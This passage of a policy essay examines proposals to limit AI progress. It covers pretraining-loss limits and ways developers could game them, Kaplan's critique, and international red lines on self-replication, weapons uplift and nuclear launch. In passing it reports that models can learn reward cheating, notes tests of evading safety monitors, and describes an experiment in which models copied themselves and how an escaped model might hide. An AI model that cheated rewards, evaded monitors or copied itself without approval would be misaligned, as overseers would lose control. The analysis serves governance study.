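So far, OpenAI has proposed an exact scale but not the number on it that would trigger a limit. The condition for moving past a limit is also still in words, since somebody would have to decide whether people can monitor a model well enough. Even with an agreed number, companies could argue over that decision as they now do over "many" and "hardened".

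In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay, Downes (2026) goes too far in dismissing "evolving limits" as a fancy way of saying there are none. A limit that rises only after a company has proved its safeguards would still bind until then. But Altman said the limits could increase as confidence in safety measures grows, and a company eager to release its next model may become confident quickly.

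A late decision could also do more harm than it would have a year earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which would give rival companies little time to reach an agreement.

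### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

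| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. On Epoch AI's own version, the best models have improved by 16.6 points a year, so if the two scales are similar, the gap equals about 11 months of progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

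A limit on loss can also block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3, which scores 149, but not GPT-4.5, which scores 137. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss therefore indicates that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

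Another drawback is that developers can change the number through the way they train a model or format the test, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. For example, suppose a model's total loss on a 250-token passage is 200, an average of 0.80 per token. If the developer divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total is still 200 but the average rises to 1.00, which makes the model look much further from the limit.

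Measuring loss per character would fix that problem, but other tricks are harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but a company might be able to hide a subtler version, for example by training on data that makes the model predict the test text badly in a way that is hard to undo.

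OpenAI had little reason to do any of this when perplexity was only a research tool, because its researchers wanted an accurate reading. Under a limit, a company would benefit from looking worse than it was. Even without cheating, companies are difficult to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so a loss of 0.75 at one doesn't mean the same as 0.75 at the other.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them by cheating. If heavier reinforcement learning makes models harder to control, a company could obey the limit and end up with a more dangerous model at the same level of ability.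 That would be worse than ordinary gaming of the limit, which leaves the original danger in place.

Pachocki had already named the neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies as challenges, and had asked for "other measurements" besides perplexity. Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly to a limit based on loss alone.

### How much progress a limit would leave

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the gap using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Anyone can download these models, so Ivanov could calculate the perplexity of each one on the same text.

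Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. In this equation, scores at the same loss rise by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

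If those rates held under a limit on perplexity, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Models that would otherwise gain 26.6 points in two years would gain 13.8. At the two ends of the interval, progress would run at about a third and three-quarters of its normal speed.

Ivanov got similar results when measuring perplexity on code, web pages and other text. That is reassuring, because critics had suspected that OpenAI's losses fell partly because newer models train on more code. But 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. The estimate also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would put more money into the other parts of development, so scores at a fixed loss might rise faster than before. But scores might rise more slowly if reinforcement learning produces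 smaller gains once the pretrained model stops improving.

OpenAI's history suggests that the effect of a limit would depend on when it was imposed. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed the company in that time, even though Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. In 2026 pretraining is improving quickly again, so a limit imposed now would have a much larger effect.

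### Whether a leaky limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, prefer other ways of slowing AI development but think the proposal would do some good even as it stands. They argue that the point about reinforcement learning shows only that the limit is incomplete, and that half the usual speed still leaves more time for safety work than full speed. They expect that people would notice flagrant gaming, and that developers could then improve the standard, much as the Commerce Department did with its chip rules.

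The department could impose its 2023 rule on Nvidia, but a voluntary standard changes only if the companies that benefit from a gap agree to close it. Larsen and colleagues therefore want an outside judge, with auditors who could read the training code and try to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. They think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text, which would also make the companies' figures comparable.

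Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run. If someone then relaxed or broke the limit, companies could use all of those methods at once and quickly return to near the original trend. Thieves could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. The delay would still be worthwhile if the extra time for safety work mattered more than the faster progress later. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict the discovery of new methods as well, though that restriction would be much harder to express as a number.

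### Combining several measures

According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead use three measures together: a capability score for the finished model (such as the Epoch index), a direct test of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also place outside auditors inside the companies. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

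Using several measures makes a rule harder to game only if the rule combines them well. By Kaplan's figures, if developers had set a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 140, a rule triggered by crossing either limit would have stopped o1 and o3 for their scores and GPT-4.5 for its loss. None of them would have been stopped if the rule had required a model to cross both. The 2022 chip rule did require a chip to cross both of its limits, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one feature.

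A rule that applies when a model crosses any one of several limits misses fewer dangerous models but stops more safe ones. If three measures each wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they would flag about 27 percent. Companies facing that many false alarms would press for exceptions, and someone would have to judge each request.

Such a rule can still be exact, since anyone with the three results could tell whether a model had crossed a limit. But the measures themselves make it less clear. A capability score depends on the choice of tests. Whether a model can evade monitors depends on which monitors the testers use and how hard they try to help the model. AI's effect on research is even harder to measure, as Anthropic found when it had to rely on a survey of 16 employees.

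If a committee weighed all three together, developers would again be relying on the "holistic judgment" in OpenAI's framework. They could keep more clarity by setting fixed limits on loss and on the capability score, and allowing the other two measures to add restrictions but not lift them. A company could still dispute whether its model had evaded a monitor, but winning that dispute wouldn't exempt the model from either fixed limit.

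Anthropic has also adopted a limit that doesn't depend on measuring a model's ability. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An auditor could check the wait from dated records, and a company couldn't shorten it by making a model look weaker, unless it denied that the model was a frontier model. But the wait is the same for a slightly better model as for a far more dangerous one, and when it ends the company may proceed even if no one has learned how to monitor the model.

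## Proposed international red lines for AI

A company can impose a 14-day wait on itself, but an international limit needs the consent of rival governments. The quickest way to get them to sign is to use wording that each can interpret in its own favor. It is unclear whether states can agree on an exact line for AI or only on a vague one.

### Two appeals from outside government

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five limits, which Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. No AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". No system should act to "unduly increase its power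 and influence", substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The terms "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" set no exact thresholds, which is partly why scientists from rival countries could sign.

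A larger appeal followed in September 2025, when two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

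The campaign asked for clear red lines without saying where any of them should be. It lists ten examples on its website but endorses none of them, and it leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". The organizers also deliberately avoided centering the text on human extinction, because they expected that most of the former heads of state and the organizations would then have refused to sign. To get those signatures, the organizers wrote more vaguely about losing "meaningful human control".

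### Where governments stood by December 2026

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed that AI systems would be dangerous if they evaded human oversight or helped non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. They promised to identify thresholds but did not set any.

At a meeting in France in June 2026, G7 leaders pledged closer coordination and asked officials to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability and jobs (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Leaders push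 for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*).

That same week, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect wrote in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that more than 27 heads of state and government had backed a call for AI to remain under human control. The three groups wanted governments to go further and open negotiations on international thresholds. They also wanted a limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, until developers can do it safely. They complained that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

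UN Secretary-General António Guterres also said in September that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

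That schedule runs almost a year past the campaign's deadline. In early December 2026 there was still no international agreement on red lines for AI. The campaign's organizers had suggested that a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement could at least start treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

### What earlier treaties gave up

The organizers answer doubts about feasibility by listing treaties that rivals have signed. Those treaties show that states have given up various things to reach agreement, and precise wording is only one of them.

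The Non-Proliferation Treaty draws an exact line, recognizing as nuclear powers only the states that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The date favored the five states that qualified, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The Biological Weapons Convention, which won wide support, bans biological agents according to the purpose they are held for, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines bans them outright, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and nearly universal membership, though Syria still used chlorine as a weapon after joining.

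The organizers find the mine treaty encouraging because smaller countries produced it without the great powers. That approach would work less well for AI. A country that gives up mines restrains its own army whatever the great powers do, but an advanced AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the developers of the strongest models. Members could still bar noncompliant models from their markets, which might be expensive for a developer if the group were large enough.

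### Uses, behaviors and capabilities

Proposed red lines for AI forbid different kinds of things, and the differences matter for judging whether a line has been crossed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sorts its examples into uses and behaviors, but it describes behaviors as what AI systems "can do", which conflates what a system does with what it is able to do.

| What the line forbids | Example | What would count as crossing |
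|---|---|---|
| A use | AI control of nuclear launch | A government hands the decision to software |
| A behavior | Self-replication without permission | A system copies itself |
| A capability | Enough skill to help make a mass-casualty weapon | A developer builds a system that could help, even if nobody asks it to |

Red lines on the same danger can restrict either what AI systems do or what they are able to do. *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, proposes that AI systems must not copy themselves, whereas the scientists in Beijing wanted systems to be unable to do so. A model that could copy itself but never did would comply with the article's red line but violate the scientists' version.

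### Who decides to launch

In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Software that launched a nuclear missile without any person's approval would clearly violate this agreement. The agreement is harder to apply when software detects an attack, estimates its size and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to accept or refuse, because the president's approval may be only a formality.

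Experts at the December 2025 Athens Roundtable in London, an annual meeting on AI and the law, doubted that outsiders could ever tell a real decision from "rubber-stamping", according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. A state could meet the red line on paper by keeping one officer on duty whose only task is to approve what the computer recommends. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command system closely enough to check. Even if one did, it could change the software after the inspectors left.

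The agreement may hold anyway, and was probably easy to reach, because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Broader versions would require states to give up more, because they could cover warning and planning software, which armed forces have more reason to want. The campaign's example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", and Guterres told the Security Council in November that integrating AI with nuclear command and communication systems was a recipe for catastrophe (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

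### Copying without permission

Self-replication looks like a better candidate for an exact line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts it with "power-seeking". Almost any useful assistant gathers information and resources, so it is hard to say when one has gained undue power. But copying is an identifiable event, and an investigator can look for a second set of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

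A red line against unapproved copying of an AI model is difficult to apply because it is unclear what counts as approval. When more people use an online AI service, its servers automatically start additional copies of the model. Engineers approved the system that makes these copies, but nobody approves each one. A developer could evade the red line by writing one broad permission in advance and treating every later copy as approved.

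An experiment has already produced this kind of argument. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two freely downloadable models the tools to copy themselves and told them to do so. One succeeded in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent, and the researchers announced that AI had passed the self-replicating red line. Skeptics could answer that copying files on request is an ordinary computing task. The Beijing wording supports both sides, because the models had shown the ability but a person had asked for the copies.

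A narrower trigger would be a copy running on a computer that the model's operator does not control. This would exclude routine copies and catch an escaped model, but it would miss a model that secretly copied itself inside its developer's data center. Participants in London proposed checking for violations by having companies that rent out computing power log large AI workloads. These logs would not show a copy on a hijacked machine whose owner did not know it was there.

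Self-improvement, the other half of the Beijing line, is even harder to limit. The participants noted that developers already use AI to train and improve AI, and that the process has no natural point at which to draw a line. Any limit would therefore be arbitrary in Altman and Miller's sense, much like a limit on perplexity.

### Help with weapons

World Economic Forum contributors concede that a ban on AI systems that substantially help people make biological or chemical weapons is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. For example, directions that are useless to a student may save a trained chemist a month of work.

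Developers try to measure the help a model gives through uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Anthropic gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours to plan unfamiliar laboratory work, some with Claude Opus 4.6 and some with only the internet. A study that small can easily miss a real effect or suggest a false one. Suppose four of ten people succeed with a model and two of ten without it, a doubling of the success rate. If the model made no difference and the same six people would have succeeded anyway, chance would still put at least four of them in the model's group about 31 percent of the time.

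The choice of comparison can also let developers game the red line. If the comparison group may use last year's model, the study measures only one year's progress. Under a line against any model that raises success by 50 percent, five successive models could each raise it by 20 percent over the one before without crossing the line. Together they would make success about two and a half times as likely. The developers would be advancing in small steps, like Schelling's child wading into the water. A treaty could prevent this by permanently fixing the comparison at, for example, what people could do without any AI.

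Government testing institutes could run these studies, but they could not publish the most informative results without helping the people the red line is meant to stop. Other countries would therefore have to trust the institutes' conclusions. For this reason, some participants in London preferred to use the existing conventions on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and ask courts to extend those bans to AI. That would avoid negotiating a new and perhaps weaker treaty, though the courts would still have to decide how much help from AI the bans allow.

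### Clear, obviously unacceptable and universal

The World Economic Forum article states that a red line should ideally have three properties. It should be clear, meaning well defined and measurable. Violating it should be obviously unacceptable, meaning a severe harm that nearly everyone condemns. It should also be universal, applying in the same way across places and times. The article lists nine sample lines and states that several do not meet all of these criteria.

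A clear red line often forbids conduct that isn't obviously unacceptable. "No AI system may copy its own weights" is about as clear as a rule can be, but it forbids routine backups, which nobody finds shocking. An exception for approved copies would make violations more alarming, but people could then dispute whether a copy was approved. A rule that AI must disclose that it isn't human is also clear, but a customer-service program that calls itself Anna breaks it without doing anyone severe harm.

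A precise red line can also be harder for every country to accept. Countries have different defamation laws and protect different groups from discrimination. A treaty that adopted one country's list of protected groups could lose the support of other countries, while a treaty that only condemned "discrimination" would let each government define the term. UNESCO's 193 member states chose general wording in 2021, when they all adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding, and "mass surveillance" is vague enough that a government can endorse the ban while claiming that its own use of cameras is ordinary policing.

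The red lines most likely to combine all three prohibit acts that are both clear-cut and terrible, such as an unapproved nuclear launch. Even there, agreement weakens as soon as the wording covers the systems around the launch rather than the launch itself.

### What experts want from a threshold

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on these questions in the fall of 2024. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They were given definitions of two terms: a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a developer adds, and a capability threshold is a level of ability considered together with those safeguards.

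| Statement | Red lines: mean | Capability thresholds: mean |
|---|---|---|
| They should exist | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| They should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| They should determine whether to withdraw or shut down a released system | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| After a crossing, the company should tell an independent public body | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| After a crossing, the company should pause | 1.27 | 0.83, if it cannot add adequate safeguards |

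Respondents wanted a firmer response to a red line. The statement they supported most strongly in the whole survey, with a score of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. Expressing thresholds as numbers scored only 0.62, and nearly a third of respondents were neutral on it, the largest neutral share for any statement. These experts apparently cared more about whether outsiders could check a line than about whether it was numerical.

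The result is weak evidence of what governments would accept. About 61 percent of respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, Britain or France, and Schuett and colleagues point out that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Finding a way to verify a red line is also harder than agreeing that red lines should be verifiable.

A year later, the London meeting's session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. They could name the dangers, but the trigger points for slowing or stopping development were still "yet to be defined". Many warned that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical means of verification. The Future Society reports a strong consensus that independent testers should examine models before release, and a broad preference for gradual steps through existing laws, public purchasing and standards over waiting for an ambitious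 treaty.

They disagreed with some of industry about proof. Several participants thought that demanding "quantifiable evidence" of psychological harm before acting could mean never acting.

### When nobody enforces the line

Participants in London also widely agreed that enforcement could come only after governments had settled on red lines and basic commitments. Some AI safety writers think that order is dangerous. They observe that earlier proposals would have barred AI from acting independently on the internet, which companies now sell as a feature. Each time a model reaches a forbidden ability, people argue about definitions and the product stays on sale. On this view, each ignored red line weakens the next, and when an AI-assisted attack kills people, the public may see it as another broken limit rather than an emergency.

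A red line could lose credibility quickly if crossings go unpunished. Suppose people think a new line is equally likely to be serious or symbolic, and expect governments to enforce serious lines 80 percent of the time and symbolic ones 10 percent. After one clear crossing goes unpunished, their estimate of the chance that the line is serious should fall from 50 percent to about 18 percent, and after a second, to about 5 percent.

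That arithmetic assumes everyone knows the line was crossed. In a gray-zone case, observers learn less from inaction, because the government may have judged that the line had not been crossed. Vague wording therefore protects a line's reputation for a while by hiding the failure to enforce it, but developers who know they went unpunished may still conclude that the line won't be enforced.

Defenders of red lines reply that gray zones don't make a line useless. The essay on the OECD's site recommends defining what conduct is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the gap. For self-replication, an automatic backup could count as acceptable and an unauthorized copy on a stolen server as unacceptable. Regulators could act on clear violations immediately while they debated the rest. The essay would put the burden of proof on developers, but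 concedes that makers of current language models probably can't prove their systems will stay within a red line.

Another reply to the objection that companies will ignore or move red lines is that doing so is a signal, because a stated line lets outsiders identify when a company crossed it. Critics can then cite the broken promise, but that changes the developer's conduct only if someone with power over the developer cares. Laws against murder are still useful when people break them because police and courts usually respond. The objection is therefore persuasive against a long list of lines with no means of enforcement, but much weaker against a single line that a regulator is ready to enforce.

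### Europe's ban on "nudification" apps

The European Union drew one such red line on December 2, 2026, when it began to ban AI apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

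An exact rule suits this subject because most people find the conduct obviously unacceptable and a regulator can test a suspicious app without access to a secret laboratory. There were also real cases to respond to by early 2026, when British and European regulators opened investigations into X over sexualized images that users had made with its chatbot, Grok.

A seller could still try to evade the ban by calling the app a swimsuit fitting room or running it from a country that ignores European fines. General image generators are harder to judge than apps built to make the banned images, because a user may get around the developer's safeguards, and someone then has to decide whether the developer did enough to prevent it. Despite these uncertainties, the ban clearly covers apps built to make such images.

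The EU also had advantages that a worldwide agreement would lack. Its member states can pass such a law by qualified majority, so no single government could veto the wording, and they share courts that can settle what the law means. The ban is also narrow, covering none of the dangers on the Beijing scientists' list, such as self-replication and help with weapons.

The same amendment to the AI Act postponed the broader duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to spell out those duties were not ready.
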